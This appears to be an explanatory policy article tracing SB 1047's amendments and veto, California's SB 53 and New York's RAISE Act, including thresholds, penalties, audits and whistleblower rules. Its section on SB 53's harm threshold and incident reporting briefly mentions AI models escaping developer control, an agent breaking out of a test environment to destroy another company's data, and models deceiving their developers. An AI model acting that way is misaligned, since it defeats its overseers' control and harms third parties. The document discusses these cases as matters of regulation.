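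Other parts of the bill had become narrower by then. The committee's list of duties no longer included refraining from training a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer could train and test such a model, but could not release it or use it commercially. To be covered, a model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power, and the clause covering smaller models with similar performance was gone.

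The committee's analysts said the bill had attracted "commentary, consternation, and misconception" and pointed out that it neither licensed AI development nor banned models above a compute threshold. They also answered a common fear among open-source developers, who publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, that they would have to be able to switch off copies belonging to strangers. The first version defined a full shutdown to include all copies and derivatives of a model on machines in a person's custody, control or possession. In the final version, the shutdown duty covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

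### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning a finished model on new data can cheaply remove its safeguards. The February text exempted "derivative" models from most duties and made the original developer responsible for preventing harm from them. It set no limit on how much someone else could change a model before becoming responsible for it. A company that published its model's parameters could therefore have been responsible for every later version.

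By June, the bill treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations as the developer of a new covered model. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible. At six operations per parameter per token, someone fine-tuning a 400-billion-parameter model would need about 12.5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, nearly as much text as developers used to train whole models at the time.

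The Assembly committee's analysts doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of changes. They cited OpenAI's statement that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, and estimated that this many examples would contain about 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, which the analysts said might be unreliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. The committee responded by letting the Division revise both compute thresholds from 2027.

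In August, legislators added a condition that the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million. This reassured start-ups but probably changed little at first. If an H100 achieves 40% of its peak speed and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $42 million, so the new condition would matter only after prices had fallen by about three quarters.

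The added words may have had a larger, unintended effect. The drafters put the same $10 million minimum into the definition of a "covered model derivative", the term for copies for which the original developer remained responsible. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, even though the analysts had worried about exactly this kind of cheap fine-tuning. A court might have read the clause differently, or held that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm.

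### Could developers go to jail for honest mistakes?

The perjury clause was expanded before it was removed. In February, the operative text mentioned perjury only for the positive safety determination. By April 16, the clause also covered the certification a developer filed after testing an exempt model and the annual certification for other models, which the chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign.

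In June, the start-up investor Y Combinator and more than a hundred founders sent legislators a letter against the bill. They argued that the perjury clause could send AI developers to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. A partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar claim. Wiener wrote to both firms on July 1 and called the claim false. He argued that perjury requires knowingly lying, so a developer who made a mistake in good faith would not be guilty.

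Wiener was right that an honest mistake is not perjury. California's Penal Code defines perjury as willfully stating as true a material matter that one knows to be false, and sets a sentence of two, three or four years. Under the state's standard jury instructions, jurors must acquit a defendant who believed the statement was true, even if mistaken.

But the opponents could have made a better argument. Under section 125 of the Penal Code, stating something without qualification when one doesn't know whether it is true is equivalent to stating a known falsehood. An officer who certified without qualification that the company had met every requirement, but had never looked at the test results, could therefore be at risk of prosecution without having deliberately lied. The certifications dealt with uncertain matters, such as which hazardous capabilities a model "may reasonably possess". A careful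 officer could have qualified each answer, but a cautious lawyer would still have had reason to dislike the clause, and defending against even a weak prosecution is expensive.

The annual certification applied to companies training models above 10^26 operations, and a senior officer had to sign it. An engineer at a small company that built products on someone else's model had nothing to certify, and few of the people alarmed by the claim would ever have signed the form.

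Legislators cut the perjury clause in August. The final bill, the California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), instead required an unsworn "statement of compliance". The same kind of officer still had to sign it and describe how they had verified the company's compliance. Wiener's office said the bill no longer contained any criminal penalties and maintained that opponents had misrepresented the perjury clause.

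### The August amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee made the most important changes of the year when it passed the bill on August 15, and legislators made a few more on August 22. Together, these amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division. Its power to revise the compute thresholds and the job of writing rules for auditors went to the Government Operations Agency, which already existed. The Attorney General would receive incident reports and statements of compliance. Legislators kept the Board of Frontier Models, expanded it from five members to nine, and required its approval for the agency's new thresholds.

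They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". This standard had already softened once. The February version required a developer's protocol to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. By June, the assurance concerned only models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing such harm. The final text required the developer to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model.

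The two standards differ when good tests leave doubt about a model's safety. Suppose a company runs every test its competitors run, hires outside experts and fixes what they find, but the tests are too crude to establish whether the model could help design a virus. The company may be unable to give reasonable assurance that the model is safe, but it could still show that it took reasonable care, because that standard concerns its conduct. Reasonable care is also the ordinary test for negligence, which California courts already applied to companies whose products hurt people. Supporters of the change could say that judges understood the term, while critics could say that it added less to existing law than reasonable assurance would have.

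Legislators narrowed the training-cost penalties but made injunctions more widely available. In the final text, the penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The rates were still 10% and 30%, but they were calculated on the market price of the computing power alone. Under the February text, a judge could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final text listed "injunctive or declaratory relief" among the remedies for any violation.

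Under the amended bill, the Attorney General could still have gone to court before anyone was hurt, for example to make a developer publish a missing protocol, but could not have collected a penalty set as a share of the training cost for the delay. The same was true of a false statement of compliance that led to no harm or threat. Without the perjury clause, SB 1047 itself set no fixed penalty for such a statement, although California's general laws on deceptive business practices would still have applied.

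One August change made the bill stricter by moving the start of yearly third-party audits to January 2026, two years earlier than in the June version. The company had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report but did not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

### Anthropic's requests, one by one

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the most detailed public request for amendments in a July 23 letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee (Anthropic, 2024). The company did not support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if legislators made all the changes it requested.

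Anthropic's main idea was deterrence. It wanted the state to require each large developer to publish a safety protocol and to punish lies about it, but otherwise to let developers decide what their protocols contained. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic contrasted AI with a laptop that a terrorist uses to plan an attack. It argued that the laptop's maker can't prevent this use and shouldn't be liable for it, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse. The company also argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It said it had found its own safety policy full of ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

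Liability, like a fine, deters a developer less when a catastrophe would bankrupt it anyway. Anthropic's plan partly addressed this problem by letting the state act against imminent catastrophic risks.

The table compares the requests in the July letter with the text that went to the governor.

| Anthropic's request | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit action before harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Training-cost penalties need harm or an imminent threat; injunctions available for any violation | Partly granted |
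| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Included, as relevant but not conclusive | Granted |
| Cut the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | Division cut; agency may move the compute thresholds either way; Board kept | Partly granted |
| Cut the uniform pricing rules | Cut | Granted |
| Cut customer checks by compute providers | Kept | Refused |
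| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Protection also covers reports about dangerous models that break no law | Refused |
| Expect less precise and reproducible test plans | Developer records tests "as and when reasonably possible", still in enough detail to replicate | Partly granted |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the required assessment | Use for "reasonable evaluation" allowed | Granted |
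| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Removed | Granted |
| Exclude military and intelligence uses from critical harms, and drop the catch-all category | No such exclusion; catch-all kept | Refused |
| Publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, in place of filing documents with the state | Redacted protocol published, but also sent to the Attorney General, who may see the full version | Partly granted |
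| Drop whistleblower rules for contractors | Kept | Refused |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million added to the existing compute line | Partly granted |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage of a few copies | Deletion no longer listed as a remedy; secure storage not adopted | Partly granted |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours kept | Refused |

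Four of Anthropic's fifteen requests succeeded, six succeeded in part and five failed. Anthropic (2024) gave a similar assessment on August 21, when it told Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It also said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It still had concerns about, among other things, the injunctions and the auditors, who would have to judge whether a company had met a standard as loose as reasonable care.

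The requests differ greatly in importance. The pricing rules had little to do with catastrophic risk, and few people regretted their removal. The limit on penalties changed how the whole bill worked. The legislature gave up more on false statements than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to act against a developer that lied about its protocol, even if no harm followed.

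Wiener openly credited Anthropic, saying that the amendments took its concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times reported on August 16, 2024. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes him as saying that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". His statements are good evidence that Anthropic asked for the changes, but other opponents had wanted several of the same ones, so it is harder to say whose request was decisive.

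### What the other opponents wanted

Most of the other large companies opposed the bill without offering to support a revised version. OpenAI wrote to Wiener on August 21, after the main amendments. It argued that Congress should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its head office. He also noted that OpenAI had not criticized any specific provision.

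Meta was more concerned about open source, since it published the parameters of its Llama models. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta vice president Rob Sherman argued that the bill would endanger open models that small businesses relied on, and that it would "rely on standards that do not exist". His complaint about standards had some merit for the early versions, which required developers to follow guidance that the state had not yet written. The final version only required them to "consider" such guidance.

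Google opposed the bill too, in part through trade associations. The Assembly committee's June analysis lists the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress among the opponents. Google belonged to TechNet and helped fund Chamber of Progress.

Investors spoke mainly for start-ups. Y Combinator and its founders wanted the state to regulate people who misuse AI rather than those who build it. In its August 2 reply to Wiener's July letter, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) accepted that he meant well but argued that the bill would discourage investment, weaken America's lead in technology and fail to achieve its own goals. Few start-ups would have had direct duties under the bill because of its $100 million test. The start-ups' stronger argument was that they depended on models from larger companies, which might stop publishing parameters if they were held responsible for how others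 used them.

Academics disagreed about the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in August that it would punish original developers for other people's misuse, and that its shutdown requirement would discourage the open models university researchers need. The same month, the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell joined the law professor Lawrence Lessig in a letter that called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation.

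The opposition from members of Congress was unusual because they were Democrats opposing a fellow Democrat's state bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected to much of the bill but supported some provisions in a letter to Wiener that the committee's Democrats published. On August 15, she and seven other California members wrote to Newsom that they would support a veto if the bill passed in its existing form. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, announced her opposition to the bill the next day.

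### Who changed their minds

The amendments won over few declared opponents. Anthropic moved from refusing support to cautiously endorsing the bill, although it never formally backed it. In a second letter, sent to the Speaker of the Assembly on August 19, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) praised the added "flexibility and clarity" but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said on August 26 that California should probably pass the bill, but he had not previously campaigned against it.

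The three organizations that sponsored the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, continued to support it through every change.

Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the Assembly vote on August 28 as 48–16 and the final Senate vote the next day as 30–9. Only one senator had voted against the broader version that the Senate passed in May, before three months of amendments meant to answer objections.

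### The veto

The governor did not adopt most of the industry's objections. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he rejected the views that there was no problem to solve and that California should leave national security risks to the federal government. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe to act. He also wanted "severe consequences for bad actors", but did not say whether these should include prison.

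Governor Newsom objected mainly to using cost and compute to decide which models the bill covered. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, applying the same strict standards whether a large system ran a power grid or performed a basic function. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI systems were developing and could keep up with the technology.

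None of the August amendments addressed these points, and an earlier change had made one of them worse. The February text covered models that used less compute but performed as well as the largest ones. Legislators had removed that clause by June, when they settled on a fixed number of operations and a minimum cost. The clause would have addressed part of Newsom's complaint, but it relied on tests of general ability, so it would not have covered a small model that was dangerous in only one field.

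His point about keeping up with technology is stronger against the cost test than against the compute threshold, because the Government Operations Agency would have had to update the threshold every year from 2027. Apart from inflation adjustments, only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. If prices fell by a little more than a quarter, a new model trained with that much compute would no longer be covered, even if it were dangerous.

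Meeting the objections would also have required different changes. Covering smaller models would have brought in the start-ups and universities that the $100 million test was meant to protect, and regulating by use would have required a different kind of law. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a law based on use could not work for dangerous models, because the state cannot enforce limits on what people do with them once they exist. Newsom could reply that he had just signed more than a dozen bills on specific uses and known risks of AI, and that SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers whose models had hurt no one.

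Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, noted that the veto came amid strong resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. In his veto message, Newsom praised the state's AI industry, which he credited with 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not name any opponent of the bill or mention perjury, the shutdown requirement or the customer checks.

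Supporters had little prospect of overriding the veto, because an override requires two thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed the Senate with three more votes than an override requires, but the Assembly with six fewer. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed, with consideration of the veto still pending. In a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

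After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend a different approach, according to a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Wiener used their work in SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

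## What did California and New York enact instead?

California enacted SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19. Both laws make the largest AI developers publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Neither contains a compute cap, a prison term or a power to issue emergency orders. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Hochul and the sponsors agreed to replace most of it with California's text.

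### SB 53 from first text to law

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a placeholder. In February he added whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, both from SB 1047. The bill did not yet require safety plans or incident reports when the Senate voted for it unanimously in May, so the vote is poor evidence of support for those requirements.

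Wiener added those duties on July 8, three weeks after the expert group Newsom had appointed published its report. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. The group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose their safety practices and outsiders check them.

The July draft of SB 53 already left out much of what the industry had opposed in SB 1047. It had no shutdown requirement, no customer checks for companies that rent out computing power, and no duty to take reasonable care. It also gave developers 15 days to report an incident, which Anthropic had requested without success the year before. Comparing the bill's later versions would not reveal these concessions, because Wiener made them before publishing the draft.

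On July 16 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stricter, with Wiener's agreement. The Appropriations Committee then placed it on the suspense file and released it with amendments on August 29. Legislators rewrote much of it on September 5, and a week later the Assembly passed it 59–7, according to LegiScan.

| Provision | July 8 draft | After the July 16 hearing | Law |
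|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Who has the full duties | Developers above 10^26 operations | Same, with revenue over $100 million | Same, with revenue over $500 million |
| Harm threshold | More than 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as July 16 |
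| Theft of a model | Always reportable | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, some contractors and advisers | Same | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Maximum civil penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change the thresholds | Attorney General | Attorney General | Legislature |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |

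The July 16 amendments also required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency. This was much weaker than SB 1047's requirement that they have this ability, and the final law doesn't list even the disclosure.

### What the harm threshold is for

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

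The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked Wiener at a hearing why the draft set the number at 100. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, later told the non-profit San Francisco Public Press that "we had to pick a number". The committee's July amendments already contain the reduction, although the newspaper dates it to September.

The threshold determines which risks a developer's safety plan, tests and incident reports must cover, but it doesn't make the developer liable for a catastrophe. The maximum penalty of $1 million is for breaking the disclosure rules, though The Public Press divided it by 50 people to get $20,000 per life. A developer that never published a plan could owe up to $1 million even if its models had hurt nobody. If a model helped someone kill 60 people, and its developer had published a compliant safety plan, followed it and reported the attack on time, the developer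 would owe the state nothing under SB 53. The victims' families could still sue under ordinary liability law, where the $1 million cap doesn't apply.

### Third-party audits

Under the July amendments, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the company had followed its own safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine that. The Attorney General would have received only a summary of the audit.

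Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee added the audits despite the technology industry's objections. Bauer-Kahan argued that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them. Her committee's analysts compared a system without audits to letting students grade their own exams. They accepted that AI auditing was a young field with few qualified firms and no settled standards, so they chose 2030 to give it four years to develop.

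Legislators cut the audits in the final round of amendments. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argues that this left enforcement relying more on trusting developers than on checking them, since the state would learn of most violations only if an insider spoke up. It also points out that published safety plans could help plaintiffs, because courts can use them to judge the industry's standard of reasonable care.

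Removing the audits has had no practical effect yet, and the legislature could restore them before 2030. But the committee had wanted a fixed date partly to create demand for auditors, and without one, fewer firms have a reason to enter the business. A large developer must still say how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it can comply by saying that it used none.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

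The July text covered any unauthorized access to a model's parameters, and any change to or theft of them. The law requires a report only if the event results in death or bodily injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. The danger therefore starts with the theft, and an injury may follow months later.

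Some narrowing was arguably justified because the July wording could have covered an employee who opened the wrong file. Legislators could have fixed that by limiting the duty to serious thefts.

They also narrowed the rule on loss of control. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment, breaks into another company's network and destroys data, but nobody is physically hurt. The July version of the bill would have required a report because property was damaged. The enacted law generally requires a report only if the escape caused damage on a catastrophic scale, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

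The enacted version also dropped a duty to tell the state when a model first reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. For a released model, the public may still learn this from the report the developer publishes at launch. For a model the developer uses only internally, the state receives a confidential summary of the risk assessments, normally every three months. The July version would have made those assessments public, on whatever schedule the developer chose.

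### Revenue and penalties

The July 8 draft had no revenue threshold. The committee added a $100 million threshold to spare start-ups, and its analysts noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in its proposal for transparency rules. Legislators raised the threshold to $500 million in September. By the Public Press's count, the law then covered five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

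The September text also widened the law by giving every developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations some basic duties, such as reporting critical incidents. The version that followed the July hearing had placed no duties on such developers if they earned less than $100 million. However, according to the committee's September analysis, the civil penalty applies only to large developers. SB 53 therefore sets no fine for a well-funded laboratory with little revenue that fails to report an incident, although California's general law against unlawful business practices might cover such a case.

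The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the $10 million figure in the July amendments applied only to a developer that knowingly broke the law, created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and had done so before. The maximum for a first violation of that kind was already $1 million. A knowing violation that created no such risk carried a penalty of at most $100,000. The maximum for an unknowing violation was $10,000, and a company could avoid the penalty for its first one by correcting it within 30 days.

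The law applies its $1 million maximum penalty to every kind of violation. A company that deliberately refuses to publish a safety plan, without endangering anyone, therefore risks ten times as much as it would have under the July text. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations complained that even a paperwork error could cost $1 million. They asked for a 60-day period to correct violations but did not get it.

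### Who counts as a whistleblower

The July version of the bill would have protected all employees of a large developer, along with contractors, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk. It covered reports that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk or broke the law. The final text protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The committee's analysts noted that outside testers and auditors lost their protection.

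California already had a general law protecting employees who report a suspected violation of any statute. A software engineer outside the safety team who discovers that the company lied in its safety plan is therefore still protected when reporting it to the Attorney General. The engineer has much less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law. Newsom's expert group had recommended that legislators consider wider protection for such reports, because a company can violate its own safety policy without breaking any law.

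The final protections cover a safety employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who expected a model to kill ten people would not qualify on that ground, because the danger has to be catastrophic in size. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". The San Francisco Public Press described the protections as covering almost nothing until somebody has been hurt, but that goes too far, since an employee with reasonable cause is protected before any harm occurs.

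Wiener called the law "a very bold new step" because it protects people who report unsafe practices that may be legal. The Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, railways and motor vehicles already did this and also covered contractors.

### Who asked for the changes in California

The clearest evidence concerns whistleblowers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider how they could be harmed if insiders revealed trade secrets or caused bad publicity. Gandhi did not name the companies, but he thought their concern was legitimate and that the bill had to strike a balance. In 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to drop the protections for contractors from SB 1047, but there is no public evidence that it repeated the request for SB 53.

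Mebust said the late amendments came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He confirmed that Wiener had talked to TechNet and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Anthropic had also hired a Sacramento lobbying firm, Niemela Pappas & Associates. When the newspaper asked who had requested particular changes, Wiener said he could not recall many details, and a spokesperson said his office was unable to answer. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that organizations had sent to other committees, but it cited a legal exemption and did not release any direct communications with Wiener.

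Those letters and the committee analyses show what the trade associations wanted. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the legislature should keep control of major policy decisions and objected to the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covered. In September, legislators removed that power and told the Department of Technology to send them yearly recommendations.

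The coalition's other requests failed. In a letter written after the September 5 amendments, the Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for improvements but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. They wanted it to cover risky models from small companies, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They also wanted assurance that developers would not be held responsible for models that others had substantially modified, and they saw no need for special whistleblower rules. The legislature made no amendments after September 5.

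Chamber of Progress criticized SB 53 for including SB 1047's $100 million compute-cost test, but the July text of SB 53 does not contain that test.

OpenAI wrote to Newsom that companies complying with federal or international rules should count as complying with California's. The final law lets the state's Office of Emergency Services recognize federal rules that are at least as strict as SB 53, a provision missing from the July text. OpenAI had wanted European rules to count too, but the law doesn't include them.

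Anthropic, the only large developer to endorse the bill, argued that the law would require practices the leading laboratories already followed, and that without it competition might lead them to cut back their safety programmes. This is a serious argument for a minimum standard, but it also means that the law initially required little of Anthropic that it was not already doing. The company said it would have preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for Congress.

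The committee's September analysis lists more than 50 organizations as supporters, but some were not fully satisfied with the final text. Two of them, Oakland Privacy and the Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers in the technology industry, criticized the narrowed protections.

### The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Their first version required yearly third-party audits and had a whistleblower section. Both provisions were gone when the legislature passed the bill in June. New York already had a law protecting employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so cutting the whistleblower section removed less protection than it would have in California.

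The June text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It would have required their developers to write and publish a safety protocol, keep records of their tests and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers would have had to report a stolen model if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Unlike California, New York would also have let state officials read what a company had redacted from its protocol, unless federal law protected that information.

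The bill's most demanding provision barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a mass-casualty weapon or by serious crimes that a model committed with little human involvement. Developers did not need permission to release a model, but the Attorney General could sue a developer that misjudged the risk. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

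Suppose a company's tests show that a new model gives beginners real help with making a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards fail once in a hundred attempts. Under the ban in the June text, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the release as unreasonably risky. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results, but releasing the model breaks the law only if the release violates the company's own safety plan or the company has misled the public, so a company with a permissive plan could release it legally.

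The ban was weak because it did not say how much risk was unreasonable. A failure rate of one in a hundred might be acceptable if few people could act on the model's help, but disastrous if many could. Supporters could answer that courts decide what is reasonable in every negligence case, but in most of those cases the accident has already happened, whereas the ban would have required a judge to predict one.

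### How Hochul changed it

Hochul did not act on the bill for six months. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

Before signing New York's bill, Governor Kathy Hochul sent lawmakers a draft that replaced its entire text with language "taken nearly verbatim from California SB 53", according to a City & State New York report cited by the San Francisco Public Press. OpenAI and Leading the Future had lobbied her to bring the bill into line with California's law. Leading the Future is a political group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it also campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. OpenAI had not endorsed SB 53 while California was debating it,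 but three months later, copying it was a way to avoid a stricter law in New York.

A near copy of SB 53 would have given New York California's 15-day reporting deadline and $1 million penalty ceiling. Gounardes and Bores negotiated to restore some of the June text's differences from SB 53, and Hochul signed that text on the condition that the legislature pass the agreed changes. Lawmakers introduced the changes as a chapter amendment on January 6, 2026. The amendment passed the second chamber on March 11 and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

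| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | After the 2026 chapter amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the full duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training such models | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
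| Harm threshold | At least 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney General, with reports also going to the homeland security division | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

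The penalty ceilings fell by 90%, and the legislature removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The 72-hour deadline survived, as The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026) also reports. The harm threshold fell to California's level, which widened the range of risks developers must consider.

The new office is the largest addition. The Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, has what Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad authority to write and enforce rules under the amended act. Neither SB 53 nor the June text gave an agency that kind of power over developers. If the department writes demanding rules, New York could end up with the stricter regime even without the ban, but a later governor could also leave the power unused.

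Hochul's agreement also addressed a complaint that trade associations had made in California. When someone else has modified a model, the original developer may describe the limits of its knowledge in its incident report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

The sponsors did not preserve the provisions that set their bill apart, although the Public Press wrote in December that Gounardes and Bores had kept its stronger accountability and liability provisions. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, describes the result as a retreat from the June text after industry pressure. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that several important provisions survived. After the signing, Gounardes claimed that the sponsors had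 defeated an attempt by large technology companies to kill the bill and had passed the strongest AI safety law in the country. Calling it the strongest was defensible, since the only comparable state law at the time was SB 53.

### Was a common standard worth it?

Hochul presented the law as a shared benchmark for the country's leading technology states while the federal government failed to act. Newsom had already called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

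Supporters of the compromise expected two matching laws to be harder to overturn. Before Hochul signed, MultiState (2025) argued that coordination between the states could strengthen both laws against federal preemption. On December 11, 2025, eight days before she signed, President Trump ordered the US Attorney General to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from them. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so the administration needed Congress or the courts. Its main argument was that companies faced a patchwork of conflicting rules, but that argument is harder to make when the two most important states have nearly the same rules.

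Two Andreessen Horowitz executives had made a related argument that bills like those in California and New York risked violating constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. The Supreme Court weakened such arguments in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California pork law that affected farmers across the country. The ban in the June text would still have been more vulnerable to this challenge than a disclosure rule. AI companies normally release a model nationwide, so a New York court that blocked a release could in practice have kept the model from everyone.

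New York could have kept the ban and still let developers follow a common standard. SB 53 does not oblige anyone to release a model, so a developer could obey both laws by following the stricter one. The final laws still differ on deadlines, penalties and regulators, so companies have to track both. Uniformity is an even weaker reason for New York's lower penalty ceilings, because the size of a fine does not change what a company has to do to comply.

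The better argument for the deal is that Hochul could have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. The sponsors would then have won no disclosure duties, no 72-hour reports and no regulator. How good a bargain they made depends on how likely a veto was, and Hochul never said publicly that she would veto the bill. Matching state laws are also not safe from Congress, as the FRONTIER Act shows.

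### What developers must do

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes. A developer above both the compute and revenue thresholds must now do the following in California:

- Publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it measures catastrophic risks, reduces them, protects its models from theft and manages its own internal use of them.
- Review the framework every year, and publish any material change with its reasons within 30 days.
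- Publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, including its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.
- Send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use.
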